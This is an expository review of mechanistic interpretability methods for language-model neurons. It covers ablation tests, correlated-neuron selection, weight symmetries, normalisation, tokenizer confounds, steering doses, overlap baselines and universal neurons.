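Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the selected neurons in three models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting them to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations also had no significant effect, and scaling random neurons changed almost nothing. The selected neurons meet the response condition within each domain but fail the removal and activation tests.

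Cavus and colleagues found a small effect in Gemma. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. The difference between the two results is one percentage point, or five questions out of 500. Their significance test (p < 0.001) compared zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with zeroing random neurons.

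The direction of the effect is also surprising. If the neurons caused false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy, or left it unchanged if the model declined to answer instead, since Cavus and colleagues count refusals as wrong. One possible reason is that they kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their set can include neurons that predict correct answers. Gao and colleagues left those neurons out of their intervention. Cavus and colleagues interpret the result as confirming causal control, but it is better evidence that zeroing these neurons affects question answering somehow.

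### Why the method selects different neurons each time

Cavus and colleagues also examined whether the selected neurons are the only ones that could carry the role. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron.

An L1 penalty selects inconsistently from groups of correlated neurons. If two neurons rise and fall together and predict hallucinations equally well, the classifier needs only one of them, and a small change in the training data can change which one it keeps. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the TriviaQA data and repeated the selection, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.47, which for two sets of ten neurons means about six in common. Vaddi and Vaddi found the same average overlap, 0.467, when they changed only the random seed.

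Cavus and colleagues then replaced L1 with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons. Only 10% of the neurons selected for TriviaQA remained among the top-ranked ones, and none of those selected for NQ-Open did. The selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron was selected for all three datasets.

A selected neuron may therefore represent a larger group of correlated neurons. This would explain why a handful of neurons can detect hallucinations even though zeroing them changes little, since the rest of the group remains active. It also means researchers shouldn't treat a particular neuron's index as a discovery until the selection has returned it repeatedly.

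### Several concepts in one neuron

If a unit responds to several concepts at different levels, it is hard to test its specificity by zeroing the whole unit. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Their "neurons" are residual coordinates, and their concepts are categories of text, such as sports and business news. For each category, a coordinate's values usually follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the curves for different categories often have different centres.

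Their method gives each category the range

mean ± 2.5 × standard deviation

and sets a coordinate to zero only when its value falls inside the range for the target category. Suppose a coordinate averages 2.0 on sports and 3.5 on business, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The sports range runs from 1.0 to 3.0. Zeroing within it affects about 99% of the sports values but only about 11% of the business values, whereas zeroing the whole coordinate affects all of both. If business averaged 2.4 instead, the range for sports would also catch about 93% of the business values, and the method would offer little protection.

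Haider and colleagues compared the two methods on news articles and on DBPedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories. They applied both methods to the coordinates in the second-to-last layer that were most active for the target category, taking the top 50% in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Target, whole coordinate | Target, range only | Other categories, whole coordinate | Other categories, range only |
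|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The similar damage to the target category is almost guaranteed, because its range covers nearly all of its values. The columns for the other categories are the informative ones. In GPT-2, much of the harm from zeroing whole coordinates is avoidable, so it was a poor measure of how far the categories depend on the same values. In Llama, restricting the intervention to a range still destroys much of the model's ability to recognise other categories. The curves there overlap heavily, by more than 75% in 28% of the comparisons between news categories.

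Zeroing ranges also did less general damage. Zeroing whole coordinates for a news category in Llama raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.0 to 12.8, while zeroing ranges raised it only to 8.0. Some of this benefit comes from intervening less often. Zeroing an equally large but randomly chosen part of each coordinate's values would show how much comes from finding the right range.

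If zeroing a whole unit selected for one role also lowers performance in another, that doesn't prove both roles use the unit in the same way. Ranking units by average activity could also miss one that signals a role with a mid-range value. These results may not fully apply to MLP neurons, whose activations can have a different distribution.

### Whether a direction is a better unit

A researcher would also see bell curves with shifted centres if a direction spread across the residual stream represented the category. Each coordinate would shift slightly with the category, although no coordinate represented it alone. Many interpretability researchers raise this objection to interpreting individual neurons in general, because a concept may correspond to a weighted sum over many units, and the units with the largest weights are only the easiest part of that sum to notice.

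The disagreement is partly about how unevenly neurons contribute to a role's signal. Suppose the signal is the sum of contributions from 10,000 neurons. If they contribute equally, removing 20 neurons removes 0.2% of the signal. If 20 neurons supply 90% of the signal, a list of those neurons is a useful description. Cavus and colleagues' correlated groups fit equal contributions better, as does Ke and colleagues' finding that steering along a combined direction affected tool use when changing individual neurons did not.

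Arora and colleagues defend neurons with an experiment on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured m, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one, for sentences such as "The parents are". They ranked MLP neurons by their estimated contribution to m, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. Two measures describe the result:

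faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means every neuron is set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, m might be 4.2 for the full model, 0.2 with nothing, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.6 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2) = 0.9, and completeness is (0.6 − 0.2)/(4.2 − 0.2) = 0.1.

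About 200 MLP neurons came close to perfect on both measures, roughly the same number of units as with sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of individual entries in the MLP blocks' outputs. Those entries are as arbitrary a choice of unit as residual coordinates, so some of the evidence that roles are spread out may come from studying coordinates instead of MLP neurons.

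Individual neurons can also have large effects. Arora and colleagues gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of them. The researchers also examined a circuit of 257 neurons for the Dallas question, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups. Steering changed the top answer for every group except the "state" group.

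These results show that some behaviours depend on relatively few neurons. They don't show that those neurons are specific to the behaviour, because a circuit can score perfectly on faithfulness and completeness even if its neurons are also used for many other tasks. A persona may also depend on many more neurons than agreement does, because it can influence a whole response, whereas agreement involves choosing one word by a simple rule.

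### Experiments that would decide

A fair comparison of neurons with a direction would use one role in one model, select both from the same prompts, and test them on new prompts. Both interventions should change the residual stream by the same amount. If a few neurons have nearly the full effect of the direction while matched random sets do not, the neurons are a good unit of analysis. The direction is the better description if the effect keeps growing steadily as researchers add thousands of neurons.

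Researchers could test whether the selected neurons are replaceable by repeating the search without them. If the second search finds a set that works just as well, the role is not located in either set. Researchers would then have to describe the whole correlated group of neurons or the direction it produces.

A third experiment could show what the later layers use by zeroing the selected neurons, then adding back only the part of their lost output that lies along the role's direction. If this restores the role, the later layers depend on the direction, whichever neurons supply it. If it doesn't, the neurons contribute something outside that direction. The answer could well differ between roles, with a grammatical role depending on a few hundred neurons and a persona on a direction spread over many thousands.

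## Why raw activations cannot be compared between architectures

If an MLP neuron in a Llama model has an average activation of 8 during tool calls and one in a Qwen model has an average of 2, the Llama neuron doesn't necessarily matter more to the calls. The two models differ in size, layout and tokenizer, all of which affect the activations. Part of the problem would remain even if the designs were identical, because some changes to a model's weights alter its activations without changing its output at all.

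### Reordering and rescaling MLP neurons

The output of an MLP block is a sum with one term per neuron:

output = a₁ w_out,1 + a₂ w_out,2 + … + a_N w_out,N

A layer sums its neurons' contributions, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect its output. Training starts from random weights, which makes that order a matter of chance, so an index identifies a neuron only within one lineage of models.

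In a gated MLP, each neuron also has an arbitrary scale. Multiply a neuron's up weights by a number c and divide its output weights by c. Then

new activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (c w_up · x) = c a

new contribution = c a × (w_out / c) = a w_out

Rescaling a neuron with c = 10 makes its activation ten times larger at every token without changing the model's output. With c = −1, the activation changes sign, a symmetry that Gerstner and Schütze point out. Because c can differ from neuron to neuron, rescaling can also change which neurons in a layer have the highest activations.

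Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, makes extreme values of c unlikely because it favours a scale at which a neuron's up and output weights have the same length. But it doesn't determine the sign of c, and the common length can still differ between neurons and between models.

The gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because doubling the input to Swish does not exactly double its output. So c does not affect the gate values that some persona studies record. GPT-2 has no gate, but its activation function is curved like Swish, so its neurons can't be rescaled exactly either. Comparing activations in GPT-2 with those in Llama therefore means comparing numbers on a fixed scale with numbers on an arbitrary one.

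### Rotating the residual stream

Residual coordinates can be rotated without changing the model's output, if the normalisation step allows it and the weights are adjusted to match. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream at each token by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. One can fold the gains into the weights that read the result, since multiplying a coordinate by 2 and then by a weight of 3 is the same as multiplying it by 6. After folding, the norm only divides the vector by its size, which rotation does not change.

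*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves that rotating the whole residual stream leaves the model's output unchanged, provided the same rotation is applied to everything that writes to the stream (the token embeddings and the output weights of each block) and to all the weights that read from it. *QuaRot* (2024) states this explicitly for the gate and up weights of a gated MLP.

For example, suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates, (3, 4), and an MLP neuron has input weights (1, 0). Their product is 3 and the stream's length is 5, so the neuron receives 0.6 after normalisation. Rotating both vectors can change the stream to (5, 0) and the weights to (0.6, −0.8). The product and length stay the same, so the neuron still receives 0.6. A researcher looking for the largest residual coordinate would select the second before the rotation and the first after it, even though the MLP neuron's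 activation is identical.

LayerNorm, the older normalization step used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of all the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which the theorem applies again.

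They also used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the stream so that its least important directions lined up with individual coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of Llama-2 70B's parameters and kept 99% of its zero-shot performance. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a rectangular version of the same matrix can also spread the stream over more coordinates without changing what the model computes. The top 1% of coordinates could therefore be 41 in one version of a model and 82 in a wider version with the same output.

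The overall scale of the residual stream is arbitrary. Doubling the token embeddings and the output weights of every attention and MLP block doubles the residual stream, but each normalization layer divides out the extra factor, except for a slight effect from the small constant that prevents division by zero.

### How arbitrary the coordinates are after training

The theorem shows that a model could work equally well in other coordinate systems, but training is more likely to produce some than others. Ferrando and colleagues review evidence of outlier dimensions, a few residual coordinates with much larger values than the rest. If training were equally likely to produce any rotation, we would not expect large values to collect in single coordinates.

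The main suspected cause of the outliers is the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinate system. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested this with OrthoAdam, a variant that rotates the gradients before Adam calculates the step sizes, and the outliers essentially disappeared. *S2D* (2026) cites further evidence that models trained with plain gradient descent develop far weaker outliers than models trained with Adam. A large value in one coordinate may therefore be a by-product of training and have little to do with what the model represents there.

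In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary coordinates mean the same thing in different models. They compared Pythia-160M with 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from another random seed. They gave each pair of models the same 627 sentences, matched each coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other, and measured the correlation again on sentences not used for matching. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation of the coordinates.

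The drop was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Most of the agreement between single coordinates would be there with any choice of axes, and the best rotation the researchers found did much better than the original coordinates. The preference for the original coordinates was close to zero before training and grew during training, which fits the idea that the optimiser or the data creates it.

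Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found even less agreement when comparing whole sets of directions. Two models the size of the smallest GPT-2, which differed only in random seed, represented concepts in their earlier layers along directions about 90° apart, even after Oskin aligned the models by the directions they use for output. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so this is about what one would expect if the two models' directions were unrelated. Oskin also chose a set of directions at random before training and got the model to adopt it with no loss of quality.

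These results don't rule out that single residual coordinates are meaningful within one model. But they give little reason to expect coordinate 2,000 in one model to resemble coordinate 2,000 in another, or to treat the largest coordinate as the most important.

### The same neuron with and without LayerNorm

Normalisation can also determine whether a neuron has any effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP block that have unusually long output weight vectors but little direct effect on the score of any particular word. These neurons write in directions that contribute almost nothing when the model converts the residual stream into scores, but they make the residual stream vector longer. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores and makes the model less confident.

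In a made-up example, the stream has length 10 and the two leading words have scores of 5 and 3. A confidence neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to the stream, which makes its length √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5. The scores fall by a fifth, to 4 and 2.4. The ranking of the words doesn't change, but the odds in favour of the first word fall from about 7 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced the norms one at a time with a version that always divides by the same number, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The finished models predicted text almost as well as the originals. Using the same criteria of long output weights and an even effect on all words, they found the same top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium before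 and after the removal. Fixing any of the three at its average activation made predictions worse in the original model but made no difference in the model without LayerNorm.

The neurons that the paper calls inactive lost their effect, but the experiment doesn't show that their activations went to zero. The effect also weakened in a control model that kept its LayerNorm through the same amount of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning explains some of the change. Still, the mechanism predicts a complete loss, because making the stream longer has no effect if the divisor is fixed. A score that multiplied activation by output length would probably have ranked the three neurons highly in both models.

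Language models differ in where they put their norms. Llama and Qwen normalise the input to each block. Gemma 2 and 3 also normalise the output of the MLP before adding it to the residual stream. When one neuron's activation grows enough to dominate the block in Gemma, this second norm divides by a correspondingly larger number, and the neuron's contribution levels off. Tripling an activation can therefore triple the neuron's contribution in Llama but increase it much less in Gemma.

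### Tokenizers, chat templates and routing

The same sentence can give two models different inputs because their tokenizers split it differently. Llama 3's tokenizer puts up to three digits in one token, while Qwen's puts each digit in its own token. In a tool call with the order number 4096 and six other tokens, the number takes up two tokens in Llama and four in Qwen. If a neuron in each model has an activation of 3 on digit tokens and zero elsewhere, its average over the call is 6/8 = 0.75 in Llama and 12/10 = 1.2 in Qwen. The Qwen neuron looks 60% more active solely because of the tokenizer.

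Instruction-tuned models also expect a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for who is speaking. Studies that measure the last token of a chat prompt usually measure part of this template, because the prompt ends with the tokens that open the assistant's turn. These tokens differ between model families.

Templates cause more trouble for personas. Gemma 2's template has no system role, the separate message in which developers normally put instructions. A persona that goes in the system message for Llama has to go in the user's message for Gemma, next to the question. If the researcher supplies no system message, Qwen2.5's template adds one telling the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant, so a "no persona" condition contains a persona in Qwen2.5 but not in Gemma 2. Such details can greatly affect results. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B abstained less than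 half as often when the non-expert persona was in the system message as in the main prompt format.

Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small network, the router, picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer with 768 neurons each, or 98,304 neurons, but uses eight experts for each token. The 92,160 neurons in the other experts have no activation for that token, and researchers have to decide whether to count that as zero.

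Suppose a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model has an activation of 2 whenever its expert runs, and the router picks that expert for 5% of tokens under one persona and 15% under another. If the neuron's activation is counted as zero when the expert doesn't run, its average is 0.1 under the first persona and 0.3 under the second, so it looks strongly role-conditioned. Averaged only over the tokens where the expert runs, it is 2 under both. Both averages are correct, but it is the router that responds to the persona. Reporting how often the expert runs separately from how active its neurons are when it does would show this. The router also multiplies each expert's output by a weight, so a neuron's contribution is the product of that weight, the neuron's activation and its output weights.

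### Two models with identical output

The table below describes three neurons in two invented models at one token of a tool call. The usual mean and standard deviation (SD) come from ordinary text. The z-score is the activation minus the usual mean, divided by the SD. The contribution is the absolute activation times the length of the neuron's output weight vector. The last column gives the contribution divided by the length of the residual stream vector, which is 30 in model A and 60 in model B.

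| Model | Neuron | Activation | Usual mean | SD | Output length | z-score | Contribution | Share of residual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 8.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.053 |
| A | Q | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.020 |
| A | R | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.150 |
| B | P | 2.0 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.053 |
| B | Q | −12.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | −5.0 | 1.2 | 0.020 |
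| B | R | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 0.150 |

In model A, a different neuron ranks first on each measure. P has the largest activation, but it is nearly as active on ordinary text, and its output weight vector has a small norm. Q is the furthest above its own mean, at five standard deviations. R adds the most to the residual stream.

Model B is a rescaled version of model A that produces the same text. Its neurons have the values c = 0.25 for P, −10 for Q and 1 for R, and its whole residual stream is twice as large. As a result, Q has the largest absolute activation instead of P, and R's contribution is doubled. The absolute z-scores and the figures in the last column are the same in both models.

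The choice between Q and R depends on what a study wants to find out. Q is the better indicator that a tool call is in progress, and removing R would change the residual stream more. For a role-conditioned neuron, one would usually want both a change with the role and a contribution large enough to matter. A reasonable score for that is

|a_role − a_usual| × ‖w_out‖ / ‖r‖

where ‖w_out‖ is the length of the output weights and ‖r‖ that of the residual stream. It comes to 0.007 for P, 0.017 for Q and 0.10 for R, in both models.

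### What each correction fixes and loses

| Correction | Formula | What it fixes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top percentage | Keep the highest k% in each layer | Different widths, and a scale shared by a whole layer | How strong the response is |
| z-score | (a − μ) / σ | Each neuron's own scale, and its sign if one takes absolute values | How much the neuron adds to the stream |
| Activation × output length | \|a\| × ‖w_out‖ | Each neuron's own scale and sign | The direction of the contribution and what later layers do with it |
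| Division by residual length | \|a\| × ‖w_out‖ / ‖r‖ | The size of the residual stream | Whether a few coordinates make up most of the length |
| Relative depth | Layer number / number of layers | Different numbers of layers | Processing stages of unequal length |
| Matched text spans | Average of a over the tokens that cover the same characters | Different tokenizers and templates | Detail within the span, and all template tokens |

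The most common correction is to select a top percentage, such as the top 0.5% of coordinates for a persona. This doesn't account for differences in scale between neurons. In the example, keeping the top third would select P in model A and Q in model B. ARM's saliency score has the same weakness in principle, but ARM only compares models from one lineage, whose neurons start with the same scales.

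Z-scores must be computed on the same reference text for every model, and they exaggerate the activity of neurons whose activations are usually near zero. If a neuron's activations on ordinary text have a mean of zero and an SD of 0.01, an activation of 0.1 gives a z-score of 10, though the neuron may be adding almost nothing to its layer's output.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector gives the size of its contribution only if the MLP's output is added directly to the residual stream. Gemma 2 and 3 apply an extra norm first, so researchers would have to measure the contribution after that norm. Dividing the contribution by the length of the residual stream vector matters even within one model, because that length grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as Ferrando and colleagues note. A contribution of length 5 could be large in layer 2 and negligible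 in layer 30.

The first token needs special care. Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's residual stream grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 of GPT-2 Medium, but stays at roughly 300 to 500 in the model without LayerNorm. If a span has nine tokens with a length of 400 and one with a length of 3,600, the average is 720, and dividing by it would make every contribution in the span look little more than half its proper size. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and also the last when it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens had inflated their results.

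They also compared models at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their depth. This is more sensible than comparing layer 20 of one model with layer 20 of another, but it only lines up the layers roughly. Huang and colleagues found the largest differences between expert and non-expert personas at about 34–59% of the depth in Llama-3-8B, 44–66% in Mistral-7B and 47–69% in Qwen3-8B. A comparison at 40% would therefore fall within the range for Llama but before it for the other two.

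Researchers could fix the order-number example by matching text spans and averaging over the digits alone, where both neurons have an activation of 3. For a single word, de Varda and colleagues averaged over all the tokens the model used for it. But some spans have no counterpart in the other model. If one model writes its tool calls in JSON and another in XML, the brackets and tags have no equivalent, so only the tool names and arguments are comparable.

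### Measuring a steering dose

The same corrections apply when researchers change activations. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, steered models with one MLP neuron at a time by adding a multiple t of its output weights to the residual stream, and measured the size of the change by

g = t × ‖w_out‖ / ‖r‖

A g of 1 means the added vector is as long as the residual stream. Rescaling the neuron by c doesn't affect g, because t grows by the same factor that the output weights shrink by. Doubling the residual stream doesn't affect g either, because the added vector and the stream both double in length.

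Later layers see mostly the direction of the stream, since their norms remove its length, so Liu also measured how closely the steered stream points along the neuron's output weights. If the two start at right angles, as they nearly always did, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Measurements in six models matched this curve to two decimal places.

One of Liu's examples is neuron 13,312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along its output weights makes the model multiply when a prompt asks it to add. The switch happens at a cosine of about 0.3 (g = 0.31), and the output starts to degrade at about 0.75 (g = 1.1). In Qwen3-4B, neuron 347 in layer 25 made the model answer all 12 English prompts in Chinese. Liu also puts the threshold for switches of this kind at a cosine of about 0.3. Two unrelated behaviours in two model families therefore have similar thresholds,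 which a comparison of raw doses would not have shown.

The value of g at which steering breaks the model is less uniform. Liu steered with 24 random neurons in each of several models and found the g at which the text degenerated into repetition. This threshold averaged between 1.37 and 1.79 in seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, but 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. The same g that changes the arithmetic in Llama and leaves its text intact would ruin the text in Gemma.

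Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to a single dimension that accounts for nearly all of the length of its residual stream. Suppose one coordinate is 300 and all the others together have a length of 40, so the whole stream has a length of about 303. An added vector of length 30 is about a tenth as long as the whole stream but three quarters as long as the stream without its largest coordinate. This explanation seems plausible for Gemma, but concentration is not a reliable predictor in general. Its rank correlation with the breaking point across eight models was 0.67, which is not statistically significant with so few models, and Phi-3.5 is not fragile even though its stream is also quite concentrated. Leaving out the largest coordinates before measuring the length might give a more comparable dose, but it would add another arbitrary choice.

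In most models, raising a neuron's activation has the same effect as adding a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream. Gemma's extra norm makes the two differ. However high Liu set the activation, the cosine never rose above 0.19. A researcher who multiplies activations could therefore conclude that a Gemma neuron has no control over a behaviour, even though adding its output weights directly would change that behaviour.

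### Comparing weights instead

Gerstner and Schütze avoided most of these problems by using weights instead of activations. For each neuron in 12 gated models, they calculated the cosine between its up weights and its output weights. A cosine near 1 means the neuron adds more of what it detects, and a cosine near −1 means the neuron removes what it detects.

None of the changes described above affects this number. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the distribution of cosines in a layer. A positive c changes the lengths of the two vectors but not the angle between them, and a negative c also reverses both vectors, which leaves the angle the same. Rotating the residual stream preserves all angles if the norm's gains are already folded into the up weights. The cosine between the gate and output weights, however, changes sign when c is negative, so Gerstner and Schütze used only its absolute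 value.

In all 12 models, the median cosine between neurons' input and output weights is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones, so the models first strengthen what the residual stream contains and later remove some of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons have output weights similar to at least one of their two sets of input weights (an absolute cosine above 0.5), and the share rises to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons strengthen what their up weights detect, while their gate weights, which point in a different direction, control whether they activate.

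This is a much stronger similarity between families than any comparison of activations has shown, but it may not extend to every architecture. Gerstner and Schütze point out that in GPT-2, which has no gates, earlier work found the removing neurons mostly in the early layers. The method also uses no text, so it can't identify which neurons respond to a role. It could be used as a second step to check whether the neurons selected for a role in Llama and in Gemma tend to be of the same type.

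### The overlap expected by chance

Many studies compare two selections by their Jaccard overlap, which also needs a baseline. Suppose a layer has N neurons and two random sets each contain a fraction k of them. A neuron is in both sets with probability k², so the sets share about k²N neurons. Together they contain 2kN minus the shared ones. The expected overlap is therefore about

k²N / (2kN − k²N) = k / (2 − k)

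| Fraction selected | Chance overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

In a layer of 14,336 neurons, two random selections of 10% share about 143 neurons, give or take 11, so their Jaccard overlap will usually be between 0.048 and 0.057. Some studies instead report the share of one set that is also in the other, which has an expected value of k, the fraction selected. For two random selections of 1%, the expected share is 1%, while the expected Jaccard overlap is about 0.005.

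The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, which is rarely true. If only a fraction p of the neurons ever have high activations and both selections come from that pool, the chance overlap becomes k / (2p − k). With k = 10% and p = 20%, it is 0.33 instead of 0.053. Two roles could then reach this overlap just because both selections favor generally active neurons. A better baseline is the overlap between the neurons selected for the role and those selected by the same rule on unrelated text.

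An overlap calculated from neuron index numbers has no meaning between separately trained models, even with the right baseline. For the top 10% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, whose layers are equally wide, the overlap would be close to 0.053. It would be about the same between Llama-3.1-8B and a copy with its neurons in random order.

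## Matching neurons and features between two models

A neuron's index can't be used to find its counterpart in a separately trained model, so researchers match neurons by their responses to the same text. They run the text through both models, compare the activations token by token, and pair the neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

### Finding a neuron's best partner

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For neuron i in model A and neuron j in model B, it is

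ρ(i, j) = average of ( (a_i − μ_i) × (b_j − μ_j) ) / (σ_i × σ_j)

where a_i and b_j are the two activations at the same token, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation over the whole text. Dividing by the standard deviations removes each neuron's own scale, so a neuron can match another that is ten times as active.

In this invented example, a neuron in model A has three possible partners in model B.

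| Neuron | Activations on five tokens | Correlation with A's neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A's neuron | 0, 0, 4, 6, 0 | |
| P | 10, 10, 30, 30, 20 | 0.88 |
| Q | 5, 1, 5, 1, 3 | −0.18 |
| R | 0, 0, −2, −3, 0 | −1.00 |

The deviations from the mean are −2, −2, 2, 4 and −2 for A's neuron and −10, −10, 10, 10 and 0 for P. Their products add up to 100, and the squared deviations add up to 32 and 400, so the correlation is 100/√(32 × 400), or 0.88.

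R is A's neuron at half the size with its sign reversed. Signs are arbitrary in a gated MLP, so R may have exactly the same function. A search for the highest correlation would pick P, while a search for the highest absolute correlation would pick R. This problem doesn't arise in GPT-2 because it has no gates.

Any search through thousands of neurons will turn up a fairly good partner by chance. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore subtract a baseline. They multiply the activations of a layer in model B by a random matrix, which roughly amounts to a rotation, so each baseline unit is a random mixture of real neurons. They then look for the best partner among these mixtures. The excess correlation is

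excess(i) = average over the other models of ( highest ρ among neurons − highest ρ among mixtures )

If the best neuron has a correlation of 0.88 and the best mixture 0.35, the excess is 0.53. An excess near zero means single neurons in model B match no better than arbitrary mixtures.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In their reference model, 1,253 of the 98,304 MLP neurons, or about 1.3%, were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-2 Small, so size can't be the whole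 explanation.

Universal neurons are inactive on most text and strongly active on a small fraction of it, as expected of neurons that respond to a single thing. Most of the ones Gurnee and colleagues examined had a clear interpretation and belonged to one of a few families.

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
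| Alphabet | A single letter, and more weakly words that begin with it (found for 18 of 26 letters) | A subclass of unigram neurons |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | First three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medicine or places in Canada | Not reported |

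In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a particular set of next words, such as years between 1700 and 2050. The researchers also found the confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues later studied, by looking at weights instead of activations.

None of these families corresponds to a persona or a tool call. The GPT-2 models had no instruction tuning or agent training, so there was little reason to expect one that did. The syntax neurons come closest to Agent and Time neurons. The automated tests included labels for a word's grammatical relation to other words, but the paper's examples show simpler properties, such as plurals.

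The models shared an architecture, a tokenizer and their training data, which made matches more likely. Gurnee and colleagues chose these conditions to get a rough upper limit on how many neurons would match. Llama and Qwen differ in all three respects, so fewer of their neurons should match.

### When universal neurons appear and what they do

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search in five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of neurons that counted as universal at three thresholds for the excess correlation.

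| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The number of universal neurons depends far more on the choice of threshold than on the stage of training. A quarter of the way through training, the models already had more than 80% as many universal neurons as at three quarters. Most must therefore appear before the first checkpoint, and exactly when can't be determined from this study. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% did.

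Nandan and colleagues also found that setting universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, and they report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of the model. The second result is surprising, because non-universal neurons make up about 95% of the MLP neurons, and removing that many would be expected to damage the predictions badly. It needs an independent check before other work relies heavily on it. Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal neurons have unusually large weights, so zeroing one may simply change the residual stream more than zeroing an average neuron does.

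The effect was largest in the first layer. This fits the large number of unigram neurons there, since removing them would leave later layers with less information about which word they are processing. That would make these neurons important without making them specific to any task or role.

### Aligning text between tokenizers

A correlation requires two activations for the same piece of text, which models with different tokenizers don't directly provide. Gurnee and colleagues name this as an obstacle to comparing model families. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve it by matching the tokens' text. They pair the activations of the next token in each model if both tokens spell the same text. Otherwise, they add tokens to the side with the shorter text until the two texts match, then pair the activations at the last token of each.

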